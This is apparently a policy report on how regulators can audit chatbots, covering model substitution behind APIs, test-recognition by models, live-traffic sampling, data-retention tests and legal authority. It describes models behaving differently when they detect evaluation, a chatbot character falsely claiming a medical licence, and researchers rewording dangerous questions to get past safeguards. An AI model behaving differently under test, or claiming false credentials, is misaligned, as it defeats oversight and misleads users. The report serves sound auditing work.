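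*AgentProv* (2026) reports that text-based tests can also give false alarms, because a company's own system prompt can make it look as if the company has substituted another model. An app nearly always has a system prompt, so that alone may explain a difference between the app and the API.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with both problems by calculating how improbable each reply is under the model that the company claims to use. It adjusts for settings that shift all the replies together, then counts the replies that are still very improbable. With 200 requests and a tenth of the replies from a substitute model, the method's power was at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 test conditions. Adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' method and of the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had zero power in the main comparisons. But in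 one condition, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL*'s method detected nothing even with 400 requests. It also requires a copy of the claimed model, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Asking the chatbot to identify itself doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models usually named a model family and a developer, but answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. A system prompt could also make them give a false name.

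For compliance, whether replies break the rule matters more than how they are worded. A tester can have a judge label which replies from each access point break the rule, then compare the violation rates. This method ignores harmless differences in style but usually takes more replies than comparing wording. If the API refers 95 per cent of users in crisis and the app refers 90 per cent, the tester needs about 435 independent replies from each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

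### Volkswagen, and models that recognise tests

A test of the right product can still mislead if the product behaves differently during the test. In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of equipping nearly 500,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

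Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same reassuring result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their 2014 results led California's regulator and the EPA to investigate. Volkswagen began a recall that December, supposedly to fix the problem, but when California's regulator retested the cars in 2015, emissions were still too high.

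A chatbot may behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because language models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. The model classified as tests 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from standard tests, depending on the type of test, and 5.4 per cent of those from real traffic. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions, so a good mystery-shopper conversation would probably be harder to recognise. The model classified replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real traffic.

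*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real conversations, using a wider mixture of transcripts. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Newer models from the same company scored higher than older ones, so current models may do better still. Li and colleagues recommend publishing such scores alongside safety results.

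Models that recognise a test don't necessarily behave differently, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent when it didn't. Suspicion may not explain the difference, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

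### Comparing test results with live traffic

Running more tests of the same kind can't reveal whether a chatbot behaves differently in real use. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging results from tests and real use can't reveal this either. Suppose one chatbot refers every user in crisis for help during tests and none in real use, while another refers half of them in both. With equal numbers of test and live conversations, both chatbots have an average referral rate of 50 per cent. The auditor has to calculate each chatbot's test and live rates separately and compare them.

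A random sample of live traffic serves the same purpose as the drive on ordinary roads. The auditor selects the conversations after they have finished, so the system had no tester to detect. Suppose a chatbot fails to refer the user in 10 of 1,000 test conversations about suicide and in 12 of 300 live ones. The 95 per cent intervals are 0.5 to 1.8 per cent for the tests and 2.1 to 6.9 per cent for live traffic, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

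The comparison is fair only if one judge labels both sets under the same rubric, without knowing which is which. Even then, the gap could arise because real users write differently from the testers or because the live system is a different version. Replaying the openings of the live conversations through the tester's access point can help separate these explanations. If the failure rate rises to about 4 per cent, the test prompts were probably too easy. If it stays near 1 per cent, the system itself probably differs, or behaves differently when tested.

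A difference between behaviour in tests and in real use weakens a pass more than a fail, because a breach found in a test still counts, while a low violation rate in tests may not hold outside them. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a system with a 5 per cent rate of deceptive behaviour in tests, against a limit of 10 per cent. If the rate is 20 percentage points higher in real use, it is 25 per cent, and the system fails.

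### Working precautions

Regulators should test without notice, at random times spread over several weeks. They should buy subscriptions through the normal checkout with ordinary payment cards, and use home and mobile connections in different places instead of one office network. Wang and colleagues were right to keep everything on one network because they wanted to isolate the effect of the access point, but a regulator who wants results that apply to all users needs variety. Ordinary use also makes abuse-detection software less likely to restrict the test accounts, as happened when OpenAI paused one of CCDH's accounts.

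The company should declare the model version, system prompt, filters, regional and age settings, and any experiments, with the share of users in each. It should file these details routinely, because requesting them on the day of the test would reveal the test. The regulator can then check whether its test accounts cover the main versions. Cai and colleagues also call for companies to disclose exact versions, and suggest secure hardware that can certify which model is running. In their trial with a small model under heavy load, the hardware reduced the system's output by about 3 per cent. Certifying the model wouldn't by itself show that the company was using the declared filters and system prompt.

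### Retests and expiry dates

Results can go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with another team's from mid-August, using the same API and 14 opening prompts. In August the model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but by October the ratio had reversed. Williams and colleagues found that violation rates typically varied more within a single release than from one release to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. Regulators therefore need to retest a model even when its name hasn't changed.

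Automatic monitoring can show when a retest is due. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 API services over more than four months. Each check asks for a single word fragment and records the probabilities the model assigned to the possible choices. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per service, against $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. For services that don't reveal probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that compares later answers with a baseline. Both methods monitor APIs, so they could miss a change made only in the app.

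Frequent checks need a strict significance threshold. If the system doesn't change, a weekly check at the 5 per cent level has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At the 0.1 per cent level, the chance is about 5 per cent.

Every published result should state the test dates, the access point, the types of account and the declared version. It should also carry an expiry date, for example three months after the test or the next significant change to the model, system prompt or filters, whichever comes first. A regulator might keep a result valid after a minor update if a short retest finds no difference, but with 100 replies from each version, a retest would detect a fall in crisis referrals from 95 to 90 per cent only about a quarter of the time. Once a result expires, the regulator should treat the service as untested rather than non-compliant.

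## Testing rules about what a service stores

The rule "never store personal information revealed in conversation" needs a deadline for deletion, for example 24 hours after the conversation ends, because a service has to hold a message while it writes the reply. Any chatbot with an ordinary chat history would break this rule by design, so a test is mainly useful for services, or special modes, that promise not to keep conversations.

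A tester who tells a chatbot an invented fact and asks about it the next day can miss a stored copy. For example, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, temporary chats create no memories, but the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

### Where the information may be

Each place where a company might keep the information needs its own test:

| Place | Best test from outside | Why the test can miss a copy |
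|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Open the history and download the account's data | Deleted chats may remain on the servers |
| Memory feature | Ask for the detail in a new session | The chatbot may hold it but not mention it |
| Safety logs | File a data access request | The company may leave them out of its answer |
| Backups | None | Nobody reads them unless something breaks |
| Analytics | Watch what the browser sends | Servers can pass on data out of sight |
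| Training data | Question later models | Models forget most of what they read |
| Suppliers | Plant an email address and watch the inbox | A supplier may never use it |

### Planting details and asking for them later

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with 83 details each, from blood type to criminal record. In June and July 2026, they worked these details into ordinary tasks, such as drafting emails, on five chatbots. They then deleted the chats but left the memory feature on, checked the memory screen and asked about each detail in later sessions. In a separate stage, they deleted the memories as well, waited 48 hours and asked again.

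| Chatbot | Details still held after deleting chats | Details shown on the memory screen | Direct questions that revealed the detail after deleting chats and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 0.6% |

The memory screen does not reliably show what a service stores, and the service's replies also depend on how the question is asked. After a detail was fully deleted, Gemini never revealed it in reply to direct questions, but did so in 2.9 per cent of replies to indirect requests, such as a task that needed it. In another test, Copilot replied to a direct question that it did not have a user's date of birth, then gave the date in reply to an indirect request. An investigator should therefore ask for each detail in several ways.

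The 48-hour wait is too short to show whether OpenAI meets its own deletion deadline. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, but the company has up to 30 days to delete it from its systems. A detail that comes back after two days would break a 24-hour rule, but not necessarily OpenAI's 30-day limit. To check that limit, a regulator would need to ask again after the thirtieth day.

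A correct answer may also be a lucky guess. Jarin and colleagues chose unusual values to make this less likely, but they did not report asking the same questions from an account that had never received the details. A chatbot could easily guess that someone is single, but is much less likely to guess ulcerative colitis, which ChatGPT also revealed after deletion.

Investigators can control for guessing by writing 60 details, choosing 30 at random to plant, and asking about all 60. If the chatbot got eight right only by guessing, all eight would be planted details about 0.2 per cent of the time. Random codes are better still if they are long enough, but 300 guesses at a four-digit code have a 3 per cent chance of including the right one.

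### Asking the company for its records

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people request a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, and the company normally has a month to answer. An investigator can file such a request for a test account and compare the answer with the list of planted details. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analysed ChatGPT data that users had obtained through this right and donated. According to a summary by Jarin and colleagues, users had not asked for 96 per cent of the memory entries, and 28 per cent contained personal information. The ChatGPT files in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) also contained a record of each memory update, so an investigator can see when the system saved a detail.

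If a planted detail appears in the company's answer, that proves the company stored it. If the detail is missing, the company may still have a copy that it didn't find because it searched only its main database or can no longer connect the copy to the account. OpenAI exempts chats from its 30-day deletion period if it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. Such a chat could still contain a planted detail that the de-identification software missed.

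Combining this test with the first one can show that the company did not disclose everything it held. This happens when the chatbot repeats a detail that the company left out of its reply.

### Deleting the account

The investigator should file the access request before deleting the account and another from the same email address after the company's deletion period has passed. The investigator can also open a new account with the same email address and phone number and ask the chatbot for the details given to it through the old account. If the chatbot gives them correctly, the company kept both the details and a link to the old user. If it doesn't, the company may still have the details, because a new account would not normally have access to an old account's data.

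### Tracing details that leave the company

To detect sharing, an investigator can mention in a chat an email address that is used nowhere else. The address should contain a long random string so that spammers can't guess it, and it should differ from the one used to register. If an advertisement arrives there, somebody stored the address and used it. Using a different address for each service and each type of chat shows which one the address came from.

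In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to trace data in the opposite direction. They built 20 websites that showed each visiting program different invented facts, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. The facts in a chatbot's answer revealed which program had collected them. Some chatbots answered from stored copies after the websites had gone offline.

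Watching a browser's outgoing traffic gives quicker results than waiting for an advertisement. In May 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues typed set messages into 42 chatbot websites and searched all outgoing traffic for them (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Twenty-one sites sent the conversation's title, which usually summarises the user's message, to outside advertising or analytics companies, and nine sent the message itself. On 15 of the 21, one outside company received both the user's email address and content from the conversation. One health chatbot passed on a message about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

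The investigator has to use the site as a real user would. Bekos and colleagues examined nine of the sites more closely. Six leaked as soon as the user sent a message, but all nine leaked when the user reopened an old conversation, so a test with a single message would have missed three.

These leaks prove that outside companies received the data, but not how long they kept it. The study covered only websites, tested from one location in the United States with tracking accepted. If a company's own servers pass data to a supplier, the transfer doesn't appear in the user's browser. ChatGPT and Grok have since removed the trackers involved.

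### Looking for planted details in later models

A company may also use conversations to train its next model. To test for this, an investigator can plant a distinctive string, known as a canary, in a conversation and try to get a later model to complete it. If the model completes the string, that is strong evidence that it was trained on the conversation, provided that the string had appeared nowhere else and the model couldn't look it up in the account's memory. A failed attempt is only very weak evidence that the conversation wasn't used for training.

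A model can learn to copy a detail without learning to recall it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models on example conversations in which the correct reply contained a four-digit code. In some versions the code also appeared in the user's message, and in others the code was blacked out there. The team then hid the code and checked how the model ranked it among all 10,000 possibilities.

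When the code had been blacked out in training, the model typically ranked it first after 16 repetitions. When the code had been visible, its typical rank after 64 repetitions was below 4,300th, hardly better than the 5,000th expected by chance. A phone number that a user types into a chat is visible in the same way, so a model could train on it dozens of times and still be unable to recall it.

Other conditions change the result too. In one small model, moving eight repetitions of each code from the start of training to the end raised the code's typical rank from about 1,000th to about 90th. Adding other planted codes could also make a code easier to recover. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found that models remember a detail less well when it makes up a smaller share of the training text, and can forget it if it stops appearing in training. One test conversation among the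 billions of documents used to train a commercial model is therefore unlikely to resurface.

Methods designed to detect planted text also miss much of it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports detection rates of 51 to 60 per cent for five kinds of planted text, including rare words and code. A company can also filter out odd-looking strings before training, a risk that *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) examines for genetic data.

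The developer can run a much stronger test. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, a Google study, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) planted 3,000 texts in a model's training data and held back 3,000 similar ones. They then measured how much more probable training had made each text. This method can detect traces too faint to appear in a reply, but it requires the model's internal probabilities. Even so, they call low measured leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private.

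### Why a clean result can't prove that nothing was stored

Recovering one detail proves that the service stored it, if the controls rule out guessing, but no number of failed attempts proves that the service stores nothing. Suppose one company stores nothing, and another copies every conversation to a database that its chatbot can't read. The two chatbots behave identically, so any test based on their replies passes both equally often. After 299 failed attempts, the usual 1 per cent upper bound applies only to how often the chatbot reveals a detail, and the company could still be storing every one.

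Shi and Ma (2025), in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, prove a similar result for a different privacy standard. Differential privacy requires a system's outputs to be nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is in its data. The auditor sees a fixed number of outputs produced with the record and the same number produced without it, then has to decide whether the system meets the standard. Let α be the highest risk of failing a system that meets it, and β the highest risk of passing one that doesn't. Without further assumptions about the outputs:

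β ≥ 1 − α

An auditor who limits false fails to 5 per cent therefore has a worst-case false-pass risk of at least 95 per cent. This holds for any sample size, and even if the auditor only wants to catch severe violations.

For example, suppose a system answers with random 50-digit numbers. It secretly divides all such numbers into two halves and draws from one half if Anna's record is in the data and from the other if it isn't. Anyone who knows the division can tell from a single answer whether Anna is included. An auditor who doesn't know it, even with 1,000 answers of each kind, sees only 2,000 different random numbers.

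Shi and Ma also show that the test can still work if certain assumptions hold. If larger outputs are always stronger evidence for the same answer about whether the record is present, an auditor with enough outputs can keep both risks small for violations that are clearly over the limit. An auditor testing storage would have to assume that the chatbot can reveal everything the company keeps, which is plainly false for backups and safety logs.

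### Evidence from inside the company

Checking those places requires access to the company's systems. Four kinds of evidence can help:

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it can miss | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-flow inspection | Where the software sends a conversation | Routes that the test didn't trigger | Well developed for browsers, but needs the company's help for servers |
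| Storage search | Whether planted details are in the places searched | Undeclared, encrypted or reworded copies | Ordinary search tools exist, but have to be adapted to each company |
| Deletion records | That the company recorded deleting a particular item at a particular time | Other copies of the item | The technology is mature, but chatbot companies rarely publish such records |
| Attested processing | Which software handled a conversation | Flaws in that software, or tampering with the hardware | In commercial use for some AI services |

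**Data-flow inspection** follows a test message through the company's servers and lists every system that receives it. It is the best way to find where to search, but it can miss a copy that an employee makes by hand.

In **a storage search**, inspectors look for the planted details directly in the company's storage. They first hide marked text in known places to check that the search works. They also have to look for rewordings, since a memory feature may save "has a bowel condition" instead of the user's own words. The company should freeze a copy of its storage before it learns which details the inspectors will look for, so that it can't remove them. This copy has to be temporary, with tightly restricted access, because it could contain real users' conversations.

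Deletion records need not contain any of the conversation. Each entry can hold a random ID, the time and the name of the system. An auditor can then check that every conversation created has a matching deletion. For backups, a company can encrypt each conversation with a separate key and later destroy that key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. But a deletion record can't show that nobody made an unencrypted copy beforehand.

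**Attested processing** uses a secure area of a chip to certify which program is running. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, in use since 2024, is the best-known example in consumer AI. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it, and outside experts can inspect that software to see whether it keeps any data. This gives stronger assurance than a promise to delete data, because the company's other systems never receive readable text.

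The weak point is the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the keys that Intel server chips use for these certificates. The attack requires physical access to the server, which is a serious problem when the company under test owns the server. Purely mathematical proofs don't rely on the chip. They can show that a program produced a certain reply, but not that nobody copied the user's message first.

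### A test plan for the rule

Suppose a companion service promises to erase everything users reveal within 24 hours. A regulator could test it like this:

1. **Before the test:** The company lists every system and supplier that receives conversations, as part of its routine filings.
2. **Day 1:** Investigators open 120 accounts, each with its own email address and phone number, and hold one conversation on each. Sixty conversations cover everyday subjects. The other 60 mention subjects likely to trigger a safety log. In each, the investigator plants ten details chosen at random from a list of 20, including an unused email address.
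3. **Day 3:** Investigators ask each chatbot for all 20 details, directly and indirectly. The person judging the answers doesn't know which details were planted.
4. **Day 4:** The company freezes a copy of its storage, including backups. Inspectors then reveal the planted details and search for them, after checking that the search finds 20 pieces of marked text.
5. **Day 5:** Investigators file access requests for all the accounts. When the answers arrive, they delete half the accounts and later file new requests for those.
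6. **The next year:** Investigators watch the planted email addresses and question each new model.

The service fails if any planted detail turns up after the 24-hour deadline and the controls rule out guessing.

If investigators find none of the planted details, the strength of the conclusion depends on the search in step 4. Without it, the regulator could say only that investigators planted 1,200 details and recovered none by the methods listed, which would not show that the company had stored little or nothing.

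The search lets the regulator estimate the largest share of conversations that could have left a copy in the systems on the company's list. If the search finds no copies of 60 test conversations, the upper bound on the share that left a copy it could find is 4.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it finds all 20 pieces of marked text, it catches at least 86 per cent of copies like them, at the same confidence. Dividing 4.9 by 0.86 to account for copies the search would miss gives 5.7 per cent. Because either bound could be wrong, the combined confidence falls to 90 per cent. The regulator could then say: "At 90 per cent confidence, fewer than 6 per cent of everyday conversations like those tested left a copy in the listed systems after the deadline." The same calculation applies separately to the conversations likely to trigger a safety log. Neither result covers systems that the company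 left off its list.

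## Who may test, and what the results can prove in law

An official who poses as a 14-year-old to test a chatbot gives the company false information, so it helps to have a law that clearly permits this. The European Union and the United Kingdom have several laws that could apply, though most predate chatbots.

### Regulators' testing powers

| Law | Who can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
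| EU Market Surveillance Regulation, 2019 (Article 14) | National product-safety authorities | Obtain samples under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them |
| EU Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, 2017 (Article 9) | National consumer authorities | Buy goods or services under a cover identity and test them |
| EU AI Act, 2024 (Article 92) | The European Commission's AI Office | Evaluate general-purpose AI models through an API or other technical access, including source code |
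| UK Consumer Rights Act 2015 | Trading standards officers and the Competition and Markets Authority | Make test purchases |
| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Require a service to run a test or demonstration and let officials watch remotely |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018 | The data protection regulator | Inspect equipment and watch how an organisation processes personal data |

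The AI Act extends the market surveillance powers to AI systems and lets authorities use some of those powers remotely, including the power to use a cover identity. The AI Office has the same powers when one company makes both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. An EU official could therefore open an account under an invented name to check whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI, as the Act has required since August 2026. Amendments agreed that year postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but did not postpone this disclosure duty.

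The AI Office's power to evaluate models is less useful for enforcing chatbot rules than it looks. It covers the model, which may behave quite differently through an API than in the app. An official who wants to know what users see would do better to use the cover-identity power.

The weakness of Ofcom's power to watch a demonstration is that the company knows about the test, though the power suits fixed features such as age checks. The Online Safety Act, as passed, leaves out some chatbots that talk to one user at a time, but it covers services where users share chatbots they have made.

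In 2022 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, published a paper on auditing algorithms. It distinguished "empirical" audits, which measure a system's effects from its inputs and outputs, from audits of a company's governance or code. Mystery-shopper tests and probe suites are empirical audits.

### Outside testers

Journalists, researchers and campaign groups have no such powers, and a company's terms of service may forbid their tests. OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibit users from bypassing its safety measures, and CCDH's researchers arguably did this when they described dangerous questions as homework. The usual penalty is losing the account, which can end a test halfway through.

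Testers in the United States are less likely to face criminal liability than they once were. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. A federal court held that breaking a website's terms would not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, but not people who misuse access they already have. Both decisions seem to leave a tester who chats through an ordinary account fairly safe, but not one who breaks into a hidden database.

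Companies can still sue for breach of contract. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) over how it had collected data for reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive for a small organisation. In the UK, Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a public-interest defence for researchers. A regulator that wants evidence from outsiders could appoint them as its agents or ask lawmakers to protect good-faith testing.

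### How the wording of a rule decides the evidence

A tester with clear legal authority still has to collect the right kind of evidence, which depends on what the rule requires:

| Wording of the rule | What the regulator has to prove | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot must never do X | X happened | One well-documented conversation |
| The app must show a notice every three hours | The notice did not appear | A few timed sessions |
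| The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent X | The measures fell short of a reasonable standard | A violation rate, a benchmark and records of what the operator did |
| The operator must maintain a protocol | The protocol is missing, inadequate or ignored | The document, and a rate showing whether the chatbot follows it |
| X may happen in at most 1 per cent of conversations | The rate is above 1 per cent | A random sample whose lower bound exceeds 1 per cent |

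The wording of Adam's Law limits what a transcript can prove. A single transcript can prove that a chatbot told a child it was conscious, but the law requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent this, so the operator can answer that its measures were reasonable and failed once. The regulator then needs to show how often the measures fail and how much better they could be.

The benchmark might be the failure rate at similar services, the rate before an update, or the rate after a simple fix. If a regulator could show that a simple fix, such as the "teen-aware" prompt in *SAFE-Teen*, would prevent many failures on a live service, the operator would struggle to argue that leaving it out was reasonable.

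One conversation can still matter under such a rule. If the regulator sends the transcript to the operator and the same prompts produce the same breach three months later, the operator can't claim it didn't know about the breach.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania has based a lawsuit on a single test conversation. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity*, filed on 1 May 2026, accuses Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, of practising medicine without a licence.

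A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account with his government email address. He searched for "psychiatry", found many characters and chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the chatbot that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. It mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

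The chatbot also claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to be registered in the UK. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave a licence number that was not valid for practising medicine in the state.

One conversation may be enough because the state's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a licence from practising medicine or attempting to offer to do so. The Act also lets a court stop the conduct without proof that it injured anyone. The state therefore doesn't need to estimate how often Character.AI's chatbots make such claims, and its complaint contains no estimate. The state does report about 45,500 user interactions with "Emilie" by 17 April, but that figure measures the character's popularity, not the number of false claims.

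A government email address could have revealed the investigator's identity. That would have been a serious flaw in the test if the chatbot had behaved well, but it behaved badly, so the flaw doesn't help the company.

In its public reply, Character.AI does not dispute the conversation. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, a company spokesperson says that its user-created characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. According to a longer statement in News From The States, other disclaimers warn users not to rely on characters for professional advice. The dispute is therefore mainly about law, and the court may have to decide whether a company practises medicine when a character on its site claims to be a doctor, and whether a disclaimer changes the answer.

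The test was easy to repeat elsewhere. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA looked at ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Characters on five other sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Where a site had no ready-made doctor, the reporter created one by writing a description. A company could argue that in those cases the tester had asked for a fictional doctor and got one, so a regulator would do better to use characters that other people had already published.

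The state has asked the Commonwealth Court to order the company to stop. The court does not appear to have published a ruling as of early December 2026, and the allegations remain unproven.

If the state wins, investigators will need more than one conversation to check that the company is obeying the order. Users have created over 18 million characters, so removing "Emilie" would prove little. Investigators could list the characters that present themselves as doctors, draw 299 at random and ask each one about its licence. If none claimed to have one, investigators could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of the listed characters would do so under the same questioning. A single false claim could still breach an order that allowed no exceptions.

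### How American courts treat samples

Courts often accept samples, but they ask whether the sample fairly represents the cases outside it. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at an Iowa pork plant sued for unpaid time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had kept no records of that time. The workers' expert analysed 744 video recordings and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in two departments and about 21 minutes in a third. A jury awarded about $2.9 million, and the US Supreme Court upheld the verdict, reasoning that each worker could have relied on the same sample in an individual lawsuit.

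The comparison with unrecorded chats has limits. The workers could use a sample in place of missing records partly because employers have a legal duty to record working time. Chatbot companies generally have no such duty to record conversations, and privacy law may discourage them from keeping them. Conversations also vary more than the time it takes to put on boots and an apron.

The California Supreme Court rejected a sample in *Duran v. U.S. Bank* (2014). The bank had classed 260 loan officers as ineligible for overtime. The trial judge heard evidence about 21 of them, concluded that the bank owed overtime to the whole group and awarded about $15 million. The estimate of weekly overtime was 11.9 hours, with a margin of error of 5.1 hours, or 43 per cent of the estimate. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial but did not rule out sampling in general. It found the sample too small and not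 properly random, and objected that the judge had stopped the bank from presenting evidence about officers outside the sample.

Based on both decisions, a regulator preparing a chatbot case should draw the sample at random, report the margin of error and let the company offer other conversations in its defence. It should also expect a sample to prove more about the service than about any one user.

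Samples may also affect the size of a penalty. Adam's Law allows up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a service has a million child users, and an auditor finds that 30 of 3,000 chosen at random were each affected by one negligent violation, the estimate is 10,000 affected children and a maximum penalty of $50 million.

A cautious prosecutor could borrow a rule from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. When Medicare auditors estimate overpayments from a sample, they usually demand only the lower limit of a one-sided 90 per cent confidence interval. In this example, the lower limit is about 7,750 children, or a penalty of $39 million. Sampling error therefore reduces the amount the company owes, but the regulator can limit that reduction by drawing a larger sample. The auditor has to sample children rather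 than conversations because the penalty depends on how many children the violations affected. It is unclear whether a court would accept any such estimate under Adam's Law.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU already requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. The company pays for the audit, and the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold.

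The Commission's detailed rules, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, require "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. It is a professional judgement based on all the evidence, including documents, interviews and tests. It differs from 95 per cent statistical confidence, and an auditor can reach it without calculating an upper bound. The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, beyond which errors would change the conclusion. This works somewhat like a tolerance, except that the auditor chooses it rather than a public authority.

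The rules allow auditors to use samples but set no minimum size. Samples must be representative and take account of changes to the service during the year, personalisation, and groups such as minors. Suppose an auditor reads 300 conversations, 75 from each of four versions of a chatbot that ran for three months each with equal traffic, and finds no breaches. The upper bound on the breach rate is 1 per cent for the year but 3.9 per cent for any single version. A 1 per cent bound for each version would require about 1,200 conversations in total.

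### California's child-safety audits

In 2026, California considered two parallel bills on children and companion chatbots, SB 1119 and AB 2023. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) records that AB 2023 passed the Assembly but went to the Senate's inactive file on 30 August at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, the author of SB 1119.

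The bill changed a good deal on the way. The June version, described in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), required annual audits under regulations written by the Attorney General, who would receive every report and let qualified researchers study anonymised results. The final text in GovBuddy is weaker:

| Question | Final law |
|---|---|
| When is the first audit due? | By 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's launch if that is later |
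| How often after that? | Every two years, and before a major change that raises the risk to children |
| Who is exempt? | Until 2032, operators with under $500 million in revenue the previous year |
| What does the Attorney General get? | A summary from the operator, and the full report only on request and for cause |
| What does the public get? | A high-level summary on the operator's website |

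The revenue threshold probably exempts most companies that make only companion chatbots. Larger companies may be covered even if they call their products general assistants. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how a company markets it.

The law contains two versions of its audit section. The second applies if another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027, which it should under California's usual rule because it became law in September. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the bill creates a public register of AI auditors, sets rules on their independence and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. The second version drops the requirements that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury and that the report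 describe the audit's methodology, though AB 1405 has its own reporting rules.

An auditor would have plenty to test:

| Requirement for child users | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Refer a child in crisis to a crisis service | Mystery-shopper conversations and a random sample of live ones |
| Limit use by default to one hour per session and two hours a day | A few timed sessions on each version of the app |
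| Turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations by default | New accounts, checked over several days |
| Take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, such as simulating romantic interest | A probe suite, then a random sample to estimate the rate |
| Make safety features easy to find and use | Trials with representative samples of children and parents, which the law requires every two years |

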